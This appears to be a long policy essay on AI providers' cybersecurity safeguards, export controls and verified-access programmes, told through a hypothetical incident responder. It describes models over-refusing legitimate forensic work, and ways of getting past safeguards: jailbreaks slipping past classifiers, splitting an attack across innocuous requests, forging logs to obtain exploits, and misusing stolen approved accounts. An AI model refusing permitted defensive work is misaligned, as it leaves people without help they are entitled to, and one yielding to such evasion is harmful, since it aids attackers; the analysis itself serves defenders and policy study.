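In an earlier American rule, introduced in January 2025, the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models but did not restrict access to the models. The weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced models from malicious actors while letting trusted foreign organisations use them.

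The rule's text was public, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply and to comment, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". In June 2026, lawyers described the control on model weights as unenforced.

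Companies never had to comply with the rule, so its effects on defenders can only be inferred. They would probably have been slight. An incident responder sends questions to a closed model and doesn't need its weights, which the developer keeps secret anyway. The rule also did not cover open-weight models, so Hugging Face could still have run GLM 5.2. The rule might have mattered to a foreign agency that wanted to install a leading American model on its own machines to keep attack data on site.

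However, the rule would have done little about the danger that worried officials in June 2026, because someone who tricks Fable through its public website never obtains the weights. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability is what crosses the border in such a case. A control on weights protects against their theft and transfer, while safeguards on use have to address the other risks.

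### China's draft list

China proposed a similar division in October 2026. Its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

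A responder in Germany could therefore keep sending logs to a Chinese company's website, which the American order of June would have prevented if the company had been American. But the draft might stop that company from installing a restricted model on the responder's own servers, which a victim with live passwords in its logs would prefer. The exemption for public technology protects models that people have already downloaded, such as GLM 5.2, but it may not cover future open-weight models. If their makers need even a simplified licence before publishing, defenders abroad could get them later, or not at all.

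These are possible effects of a draft, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

### Taking the knowledge out of the model

A developer can also restrict a model before anyone uses it. When the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, it removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

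The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than the previous version, so attackers lost only a little. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and the method's one advantage over a classifier is that the gap in the model's knowledge comes with the download, while a provider's filters do not. A determined user could try to fill that gap with further training, though this would take skill and suitable data.

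The harm to defenders depends on which knowledge the model has lost. A hacking score measures how well the model attacks, so it does not show how much worse the model became at explaining a captured payload or recognising an intruder's commands. Those tasks draw on much of the same knowledge, so some loss is likely. A provider that uses a classifier can loosen it for a hospital's response team after checking who they are, but Moonshot could not restore the missing skill that way. The team would also get no notice that anything was missing. A responder who gets a refusal knows to look for help elsewhere, but a model that has never learned a technique may give her a confident and wrong account of what the attacker did.

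## Can the content of a request show that it is forensic work?

The content of a request can often show that it is forensic work. A responder who asks what an intruder's commands did wants a description of something that has already happened, which would be of little use to an attacker planning a new break-in. Content is a much poorer guide when the responder needs working attack code, because an attacker could use the same code. Published policies generally allow requests for descriptions but handle requests for code much less well.

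### Anthropic's four categories

Shortly after Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of the uses it trains the model's cybersecurity classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software, command and control, writing or debugging malware | Block |
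| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, guessing or stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine inside a network | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, configuring firewalls, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

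Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. It admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection, but blocks them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. This ban is broader than the one on an earlier help page for its Opus and Sonnet models, where Anthropic described prohibited uses as having "little to no legitimate defensive application".

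The high-risk category covers much of what penetration testers do every day. Anthropic does not expect the content of these requests to show whether they are legitimate because, it says, legitimate and harmful ones differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The company therefore planned to block such requests until it had better ways of limiting them to people it could trust.

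### What the safety margin does

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that each request is harmful. A provider without a safety margin might block requests rated above 50%, while a provider with a wide margin might block everything above 5%. If the classifier rated a request to decode an intruder's traffic at 10%, the second provider would block it, even though that rating means the request is nine times as likely to be harmless as harmful.

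The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only one narrow type of request past a classifier. If the classifier blocked only clearly harmful requests, any successful jailbreak would let something harmful through. With a wide margin, a minor jailbreak is more likely to let through a request that was probably harmless anyway, which is how Anthropic interpreted the Amazon researchers' bypass in June. But the margin also blocks people whose legitimate work looks slightly suspicious. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

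Much of the low-risk category lies inside the margin, so Anthropic blocks many requests it isn't very worried about. Benign requests can fall inside the margin too. Hugging Face's investigators were doing log analysis and incident response, which Anthropic lists as benign. If Fable's classifiers blocked their requests, that was a false positive by Anthropic's own standard, though Anthropic had expected errors of this kind.

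### How close the categories lie in practice

The next table applies the list to the freight company's break-in. Anthropic did not classify these requests, but its wording seems to put them in the categories shown.

| What the responder might ask | Category | One step further | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what the captured payload does | Benign (malware reverse engineering) | Fix the payload so that it runs on an isolated machine | Prohibited (malware debugging) |
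| Undo the scrambling that hid the payload from antivirus software | Benign (malware reverse engineering) | Scramble it again to test whether new antivirus rules still catch it | Prohibited (defence evasion) |
| Work out the format of the payload's messages | Benign (incident response) | Build a server that answers the payload, to see what it does next | Prohibited (command and control) |
| Find the logged request that let the intruder in | Benign (log analysis) | Send the same request to a copy of the server | High-risk dual use (exploitation) |

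A responder could need both tasks in any row on the same day, and both prompts would contain the same hostile material. Analysts often learn what a program does by running it, but a captured sample may not run until someone supplies a missing file or removes a check that it is on its intended target. The classifier has to detect the change of task from a few words, such as "fix" instead of "explain". An AI agent told to find out what a payload does might also move from reading it to repairing it without a new request from the user.

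### What changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic loosened one rule by letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. It designed the model's other safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's. Fable 5.2 kept the blocks on penetration testing and exploit generation.

It has become less clear how Anthropic's safeguards treat forensic work. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the safeguards on its generally available models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, block "most cyber work". On a help page that month, Anthropic warned that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on these models. In a later version of the page, Anthropic lists incident response and malware analysis among the intended uses of verified access, and adds that allowed work may be blocked even for approved users.

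These statements can be reconciled with the July list because the list described what Anthropic wanted the classifiers to do, while the October pages described what users should expect. But a responder who had read only the July list would conclude that she did not need to apply for anything, and might discover her mistake during a break-in.

OpenAI advises blocked users to leave out unnecessary exploit details, which makes them responsible for separating the question from the attack material. Anthropic's list leaves that separation to the classifier, which suits a responder better if the classifier can do it.

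### Irregular's five ratings

A list of topics groups some very different requests together. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, compared a request to make software start whenever a Cisco Meraki network device boots with a request to make a script run whenever someone logs into Windows. Standard catalogues of attack methods put both under the same heading, because intruders use both to stay on a machine. But Windows administrators often set up such scripts, and antivirus software would probably notice a malicious one. Making software start at boot on a network device is rarer, harder to do and harder to detect.

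In February 2026, Linder and colleagues proposed rating each request on five dimensions instead:

- Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack that the model would carry out by fully complying. Scanning a program for syntax errors contributes nothing. Scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, writing exploits for them contributes a meaningful part, and finding targets and running the exploits against them is nearly the whole attack.
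- Offensive risk is the harm to expect if the user is an attacker, from negligible to catastrophic. It takes account of how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely defenders are to notice in time.
- Technical complexity is the expertise that the answer shows, from that of a person with no security training to that of a specialist with more than ten years' experience. A simple answer may add little to what a web search would provide.
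- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve the security of the user's organisation.
- Expected frequency is how often legitimate users make such a request.

The raters ignore users' stated purposes because an attacker can easily claim any purpose. Both versions of the password-file search described earlier would therefore get the same ratings. The researchers' experts judged that the search would do a meaningful part of an attack, carried medium risk and had little defensive benefit.

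The researchers estimate the danger of each answer separately but add up the benefit across all users. Their reason is that a few capable attackers cause much of the harm, while defensive value accumulates over many ordinary requests. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the model's help raises an attack's chance of success, and risk indicates how bad the attack would be. If an answer could support several attacks, a provider can average the estimates or use the highest.

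A provider turns the ratings into a policy by arranging them as a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The strictest of the researchers' three examples uses only two ratings, and the model refuses unless the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The researchers warn that this would block many useful defensive requests. The other two trees use all five ratings, and one is more permissive than the other. The researchers do not recommend any of the three, because the choice depends on how much risk a provider will accept.

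### One captured payload, two requests

Suppose the freight company's responder has unscrambled the payload and found that it copies files to the intruder's server. She could ask a model to explain what the code does and list signs of infection. She could also ask it to repair the captured copy, which crashes on her isolated test machine. Linder and colleagues did not rate these requests, so the ratings below are the author's own, based on their paper's categories.

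| Dimension | "Explain what this does and list signs of infection" | "Repair it so that it runs" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal: a thief who had stolen the code would understand it better but still could not use it | Meaningful: a thief would have a working payload but would still need a target and a way in |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium: the code could steal a company's data |
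| Technical complexity | Practitioner (3 to 10 years' experience) | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | Significant: she could search every machine for the signs | Moderate: she could watch this one program at work |
| Expected frequency | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

The strict policy would allow the explanation, and the other two almost certainly would too. Linder and colleagues include the exact combination of ratings in the right-hand column among their worked examples. The permissive policy allows a request with those ratings, and the other two refuse it.

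That refusal depends on two debatable ratings. Few users of a general chatbot repair malware, but a malware analyst may do so every week. An analyst might also rate the benefit as significant, because running the payload could reveal the addresses of other servers the intruder controls. If both ratings changed in this way, the intermediate policy would allow the repair and only the strict one would refuse it.

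The frequency rating suits incident response especially poorly. Linder and colleagues include it because refusing a rare request inconveniences fewer people, and because rare requests are slightly more likely to be malicious. But break-ins are rare for any one company, so the requests that follow them will often look unusual. If a provider refuses them, the few people affected will be dealing with an emergency.

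Still, the ratings could give a blocked user something specific to dispute, which a notice marked "cyber" does not. If a responder learned that a provider had rated her request as having little defensive benefit, she could explain what the answer would allow her to find.

### Analysing an attack or making one

The two requests have different ratings mainly because one is for a description of an attack that someone else carried out, while the other is for something that could be used in a new attack. Anthropic's list mostly follows the same distinction. The distinction is a sensible starting point because intruders usually already understand their own code and commands, so an explanation helps the victim much more than it helps the intruder.

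Some analysis does help attackers, though. A malware author who wants to avoid detection could paste in his own program, claim to have found it on a server and ask what signs of infection it leaves. He could then use the answer to decide what to change. He would be using malware reverse engineering, which Anthropic lists as benign, for defence evasion, which it prohibits. Anthropic also acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. The explanation request therefore deserves its rating of minimal contribution rather than a rating of none.

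Defenders sometimes need to make a working attack, most clearly when they test a patch. The freight company has installed the fix on its other three map servers, but patches sometimes fail or close only one of several routes to the same flaw. The version number shows only that the patch is installed. To find out whether it works, the responder needs to run the exploit against a patched copy of the server. If the captured exploit is incomplete, someone has to finish it, and Anthropic classifies that as exploit development.

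Stolen passwords raise the same difficulty. The responder wants to know which of the captured logins still work, and the quickest way to find out is to try them, which is also what the thief would do. But she can easily reset every password on the list without testing any of them, whereas testing the patch has no equally safe substitute. A policy could reasonably have the model refuse to test the passwords and offer to write the reset script instead.

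Linder and colleagues suggest two refinements. A provider could distinguish between helping a user with a task and carrying it out, so that a model might explain how to test the patch but not attack a server itself. It could also give partial answers, an approach OpenAI described in 2025. For example, a model could write a check that sends the exploit's opening request and stops before running any payload. That would be enough to test for some flaws, but others can be detected only by running the whole exploit.

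Providers could also restrict what the user receives. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when people can get only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert, than when they can steer the model directly. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. A similar product could run an exploit against a patched server inside the provider's own isolated systems and report only whether the attack succeeded. An attacker could use it to learn which versions were vulnerable, but would not receive the exploit. However, a responder would have to upload a copy of the server, which some companies would not allow.

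### Rules that depend on what other models can do

Anthropic's July list classed finding a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models could find it too. If they could not, the list called the work "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. This rule answers the foreign-availability objection that critics had raised against the June export order, because a provider that follows it does not deny defenders help that attackers can easily get elsewhere.

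The draft scale for rating jailbreaks relies on the same idea. It has five levels, from 0 for a finding of no practical concern to 4 for a critical one, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria. If it scores zero on the first, the gain over existing tools, they stop and assign level 0. Otherwise they add up the four scores, and the total sets a minimum level. They can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

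Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it that month, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating. A jailbreak that made a model do the same thing today would be at level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is an advantage for the jailbreak scale, since assessors look at a known result and can compare it with the tools available at the time. A classifier has a harder task, because it may have to decide before anyone knows what the model will find. A request to check a program for flaws looks the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or something no other model could detect. Pogorelec reports that, according to an unnamed security firm, one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found had escaped every other leading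 model the firm tested. To apply the July rule to those results, a provider would have had to let through the bugs that at least one other model had also found and hold back the remaining sixth, which it could identify only by running rival models on the same code.

The permitted uses would also change whenever a competitor released a better model, even if defenders' needs and attackers' aims stayed the same. The Wassenaar members adjust their threshold for fast computers as technology improves, but they publish the number so exporters can check it. Responders have no similar way to check which flaws the best available models can find this month. If each provider also justifies its releases by pointing to what its rivals already allow, the amount of hacking help available could keep rising without anyone having decided that the new level was safe.

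A vulnerability's newness is a particularly poor reason to refuse an incident responder's request. Few people understood Log4Shell in December 2021, which made it most dangerous then and also made defenders' need for help most urgent. The jailbreak scale measures only what attackers gain, which is reasonable for judging a jailbreak, but a refusal policy based on the same measure would be strictest in the first days of a crisis.

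After about two months, Anthropic dropped its distinction for source code and let all Fable users search for flaws in it. The September change does not cover compiled programs, which are often all a responder has when investigating a commercial product.

### Rating errors and divided tasks

Linder and colleagues call their framework a synthesis of expert judgement and do not claim it is an objective measure. The experts differed little on how much of an attack a request would accomplish, but they disagreed on other points, such as how much experience someone needs to extract data from NTDS.dit, the file in which a Windows network keeps its password records. Ratings of frequency were highly subjective because each expert drew on the places where they had worked. The researchers recommend combining several people's ratings and, for frequency, using data on real requests.

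Even a simple decision tree can be hard to apply consistently. The researchers' strict policy, as they describe it, should accept a low-risk request with moderate defensive benefit, but in one of their worked examples it refuses a request with those ratings.

A provider also cannot ask a panel of experts to rate each message, so software would have to assign the ratings. The researchers did not build such software. If a program got each of the five ratings right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 59% of the time. Many errors would not change the decision, because the trees group several ratings together. But errors would matter most for borderline requests, which include much of the difficult forensic work.

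An attacker can also divide the work among several requests to defeat a policy that judges each one separately. In 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used its model for much of the work. Linder and colleagues treat the campaign as an example of how requests that each seem to contribute little can add up to an attack, and conclude that rating individual requests is necessary but not sufficient. The Russian-speaking criminals whom OpenAI described that year also obtained their malware in pieces.

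Trying to fix this by monitoring the whole conversation or account could make things worse for responders. In a single evening, the freight company's responder asks about an exploit, a hidden payload, command-and-control messages and stolen passwords. Her requests cover nearly every stage of an attack because she is reconstructing one. A monitor that only counted attack-related topics would rate her as more suspicious than a criminal who asked for one harmless-looking component a week.

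A better monitor would look at how the requests fit together. The responder supplies the attack material and mostly asks for explanations, lists and repairs. An attacker who splits his task into separate requests needs the model to produce the components, and he uses each one in the next step. This difference would help identify most forensic work, but not when a responder rebuilds an exploit or a decoder.

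### Should the model consider intent?

Campbell and colleagues, who studied the student competition for Scale AI, drew a different lesson from refusals of legitimate work. They want models to reason about a user's intent and authority, because the models they tested seemed to react to how closely a request resembled harmful content. Linder and colleagues also dislike refusals based on topic, but they think intent cannot generally be worked out from a request.

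Neither study can settle the disagreement. Everyone in the student competition was authorised, so a model that accepted every claim of authority would have done perfectly well there. The data therefore cannot show how much harm this would do when people lie. Linder and colleagues developed their framework on requests that experts had made up, so their work cannot show how many real defenders the framework would help.

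Few people falsely claim to be criminals, so a provider has good reason to refuse someone who announces a plan to rob a company. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from users it has verified. A claim to be a responder deserves less weight than an admission like this, because an attacker can make it as easily as a real responder can.

Details can make the claim more believable. A responder can usually supply the alert that started the investigation, logs that name her company's machines, and a payload that matches the logged commands. A model could check whether these are consistent, which is closer to the reasoning that Campbell and colleagues want than a search for the word "authorised". An attacker would have little reason to fake this evidence just to get an explanation. But he might forge a few hundred lines of logs to get a working exploit, and another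 AI model could write them in a minute.

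## Can verifying the user settle what the request leaves open?

An attacker may be able to forge a log in a minute, but a company's registration and an employee's passport are harder to forge. Checking identity also changes what a provider can safely answer. Suppose that helping an attacker repair a captured payload does 50 times as much harm as refusing a defender. The provider should help only if fewer than about one in 51 of the people asking are attackers. It should therefore refuse the public if one in five of those who ask are attackers, but answer the same request from verified users if only one in 200 of them is an attacker.

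Those figures are invented, but the two largest verified-access programmes are based on this reasoning. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was under way by April, when Helton ran into the new blocks. An identity check can't show that a particular server belongs to the person asking, so both companies still rely heavily on the user's word for that.

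### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic offered a single level of access. Approval in September lifted the default block on dual-use work such as basic penetration testing (Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). Anthropic now has three tiers, all including its Mythos models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
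|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

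An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both kinds of applicant describe their security work. For Defense Access, an organisation must also confirm that its staff need more than a password to log in, and that at least every seven days it replaces its API keys, the codes that let software use the model. From 15 December 2026, the organisation will need a login method that a fake website can't capture, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys.

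Red Team Access requires evidence of professional testing. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants must also run background checks on staff and control outgoing network traffic. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government.

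No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference.

Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real, so it probably covers the freight company's patch test, which runs the captured exploit against a patched copy of the server. If the exploit is incomplete, finishing it would probably require Red Team Access and a wait of two weeks or more.

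### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for incident response, malware analysis and similar defensive work, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Daybreak Red is for authorised security testing and advanced research, and only organisations can apply.

To get approval, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The key is a small device that proves its owner is present at login. According to Biometric Update, the identity company Persona runs the identity check, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September.

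OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how verifying a user can change the response, though with older models and examples that the company chose. In one example, a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. For an unverified user, GPT-5.5 either triggered a block or offered help with detecting attacks. For a verified user, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. It declined to try the exploit on a live website, and only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber would do so. The freight company's patch test resembles the practice-server request, so ordinary verification might have been enough.

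Daybreak Blue does not loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A responder with Blue approval has to choose between those models with standard safeguards and an older one, such as GPT-6 Sol, with fewer refusals. Anthropic, by contrast, includes Mythos 5.2 in its lowest tier. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding and fixing exploitable flaws, but even Red members need separate approval to use it.

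### Does approval end the refusals?

The best public figures come from a test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its public safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%, and its predecessor completed 57.3%.

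The figure for Blue is a poor measure of what Blue does for incident responders, however alarming it looks. Blue removes the filters around the model but leaves in place the refusals the model learned in training. The requests in the test were mostly the kind of offensive work that Blue is not meant to unlock. One published example asked for a Mac program that would bypass the system's password store and decrypt a browser's cookies. A comparable rate for requests to explain a captured payload or decode an intruder's traffic would be far more useful to responders, but OpenAI did not give one.

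Complaints continued around that time. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no figures. Anthropic's programme page gives no refusal rate for approved users either.

Some approved users are still blocked because of how their access is set up. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them, and in its Codex app the user must also switch them on before making a request. Anthropic's business customers usually have to assign access to a specific group of staff. If a company using the Claude Console adds too many people to its Red Team seats, every workspace loses access until the number falls. A company could easily make that mistake while bringing in extra help during a break-in.

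### A break-in on a Saturday

Suppose the freight company pays for Claude but has never applied for verified access. At nine on a Saturday morning, its responder finds the strange file on the database machine. She disconnects the machine from the network, saves a copy of its memory and disk, and starts resetting passwords, none of which requires an AI model. She can use the public version of Opus 5.5 to sort through the alerts, but when she uploads the payload, a classifier blocks the request.

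By ten, the responder has found the application form and learned that only an owner or administrator of the company's account can submit it. She has to reach that person at home. He needs the company's registration number and his own ID, and he must truthfully confirm that the login and key controls are in place. If they aren't, the company has to set them up first. She could instead apply as an individual, but Anthropic describes that route as for people applying for themselves, such as independent researchers. She would also be putting her employer's stolen data into a personal account.

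The company submits its application at noon. Anthropic now aims to answer within two days, a great improvement on its October target of seven business days. If weekends count, the deadline still falls at midday on Monday, and the answer may be a request for more information. If the company uses Claude through an outside cloud provider, it typically gets Mythos about five business days after approval.

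She might not have to wait long. The security website AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon, under the earlier single-level programme. Helton's approval took a few days. Neither case shows how long a company with an incomplete application would wait over a weekend.

OpenAI gives no target time. It says an individual must register a physical security key before the identity check can begin, so a responder without one would have to buy one first. A company can apply through its administrator instead. After approval, a change to the settings can take about 15 minutes to take effect.

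Calling an outside response firm may be faster. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists incident response among the services that approved partners can provide with the company's models. The partners include CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. The victim doesn't need its own approval, because the partner keeps control of the model. If one of these firms has analysts free, they could examine the payload on Saturday evening.

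A firm that uses Claude for clients needs two approvals from Anthropic, one for its own tier and one for the service it sells. The service approval takes about a week, and using Claude for a client without it can get the firm removed from the programme. A firm with both approvals can start immediately, but it must review the work and give the client only finished results. For example, the freight company's responder would receive a list of signs of infection and would have to ask the firm's analysts any follow-up questions.

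She would also have to negotiate a price and a contract during the emergency, unless the company had arranged them beforehand. If it had neither a response firm nor a tested local model, she might spend Sunday reading the payload by hand.

Hugging Face's attackers went from exploiting its dataset software to administrator-level control within one weekend, so even if an application for verified access had been answered within today's two-day target, the answer would have come after they had taken control. Verified access can help a company a great deal during an emergency, but the company has to apply for it beforehand.

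### Could a provider verify people faster in an emergency?

Neither company's programme page describes a faster route for a victim in the middle of a break-in, but OpenAI has made special arrangements for some victims. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It also admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the break-in there. A small freight company is less likely to receive such an offer.

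A provider could give existing customers provisional access for 72 hours and finish verifying them afterward. It could limit this access to explaining captured material and listing signs of infection, which would help a dishonest applicant relatively little. Attackers would claim emergencies too, so the provider would need to keep records and refuse to write exploits. Such access would have been enough for much of Hugging Face's log analysis, but it would not cover the freight company's patch test.

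It could also let an approved response team vouch for a victim after examining the alerts and confirming that the person asking worked for the company. That would be better evidence than the user ticking a box, but it would work only if someone were available at weekends. OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies during incidents, could provide some of the necessary relationships. However, OpenAI describes the pilot as training and hands-on assistance, not as an emergency service.

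### Defenders who don't fit the form

*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive contracts but leaves the volunteers who maintain the open-source software they rely on exposed. This is too pessimistic about the lower tiers, since maintainers can apply as individuals for both Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support, partly intended for maintainers, and Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

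The objection is stronger for the higher tiers. An independent researcher can't apply alone for the access that covers exploit development, however good her record. Subsidised access is also uncertain, because OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither eligibility nor a particular timeline.

Honest applicants can also fail the identity check. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Alenezi identified himself as a certified bug bounty hunter and complained that the check kept failing. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support told an applicant that there were no retries or appeals. OpenAI's newer guidance allows another attempt in some cases, but its support staff still can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI says it also removed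 some approved individuals because of a technical error, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access.

Access can also depend on location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers whether an applicant might pass the capability on, or whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access. These concerns are sensible, but companies in the affected countries suffer break-ins too. The US licence exception ACE generally lets private firms in countries of national-security concern receive tools for responding to an incident, so it is more generous to them in this respect.

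The contract might also make a small company hesitate. OpenAI's published terms require a customer to cover third-party claims that arise when anyone uses its approved credentials in breach of the programme's rules. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply, though some government bodies are exempt. Read literally, the terms could make a company pay for damage done by someone who stole its login.

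### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

An approved account would be especially useful to a criminal, and an intruder who controls a responder's laptop is in a good position to use the responder's account. Physical security keys make it much harder to log in with a stolen password, but they may not stop someone from using a session that is already open. An API key that expires after seven days can still give a thief up to a week of access.

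A real security professional can misuse the access too. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and combines them with other safeguards. Before the programme began, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) argued that vetted access could not be the only protection. A provider can look for activity that doesn't fit the work a member described, such as a hospital's response team attacking a foreign bank.

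Tighter account security can also lock out defenders. If an individual Daybreak member loses every sign-in method but has saved a recovery key, OpenAI makes them wait 48 hours before completing the recovery. The delay gives the real owner time to notice a thief, but it could last longer than the critical part of an incident.

It is hard to judge from the companies' figures whether these checks strike a good balance. OpenAI's figure of 2,000 approvals doesn't include the applicants it rejected, and Anthropic's programme page gives no approval rate. Neither company's programme pages report how many approved accounts criminals stole or members misused. Without those numbers, a low rate of abuse could mean that the checks work well, that they turn away too many honest people, or that the companies miss some of the abuse.

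### Keeping clients' data secret

A response firm may promise that nobody else will keep its client's logs, which can contain passwords, patient records or trade secrets. Anthropic normally requires everyone in the programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and its staff may review conversations that an automated system flags. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* shows that the programme at first excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping their data.

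Anthropic now lets some organisations use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. That helps a bank investigating its own servers more than it helps a firm the bank hires to investigate them. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. Joining OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't change whether an organisation has a no-retention arrangement.

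A firm can ask its client for permission or delete the sensitive parts before uploading a log. Deletion is risky in forensic work because an intruder may have hidden stolen passwords in text that looks meaningless, and the firm could miss them. If the provider retained no data, the client would be protected, but the provider would have less evidence if a member later misused the access. If the firm has promised absolute secrecy, a local model is safer, even if it is weaker.

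### Who decides who counts as a defender?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies' new power to help decide which defenders get the most capable models. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, while OpenAI says that defence and law-enforcement organisations already use Daybreak. But Anthropic accepts applications from government testing teams, so the difference may be smaller than it sounds.

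Specialized Access poses a harder problem for foreign applicants, because a European company that wants to test its own power grid at that level must go through a review involving the US government. Anthropic says that most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, so this affects few incident responders. But after the June export order, American organisations got Mythos 5 back before international partners did, which gives foreign defenders a reason to worry about depending on US approval.

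A company that can see how people use its model is better placed to spot abuse than a licensing office, but it doesn't have to be the final judge of who gets access. Anthropic publishes its main criteria and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees violations. An independent appeal would help applicants who had been wrongly rejected, though probably not during a break-in. Under ACE, an exporter can act as soon as it is satisfied that a recipient meets the published conditions, whereas a responder who meets every published condition for Defense Access still has to wait for Anthropic's answer.

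## How well would the Wassenaar exemptions work as rules for AI models?

An AI company could adopt the 2017 exemption almost word for word, so that its model gives "necessary information" about a break-in to anyone responsible for repairing the damage. The company could also use the questions behind ACE, the US licence exception: who is asking, why they want the answer, and whether there is reason to expect someone to use it on a computer without the owner's permission.

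### Five requests from one break-in

Suppose the freight company's responder makes five requests to a model during her investigation. Her employer is a private company outside the country groups that ACE restricts, and she has no verified access. The last column applies Anthropic's July 2026 list of cybersecurity uses for Fable 5, leaving aside the safety margin.

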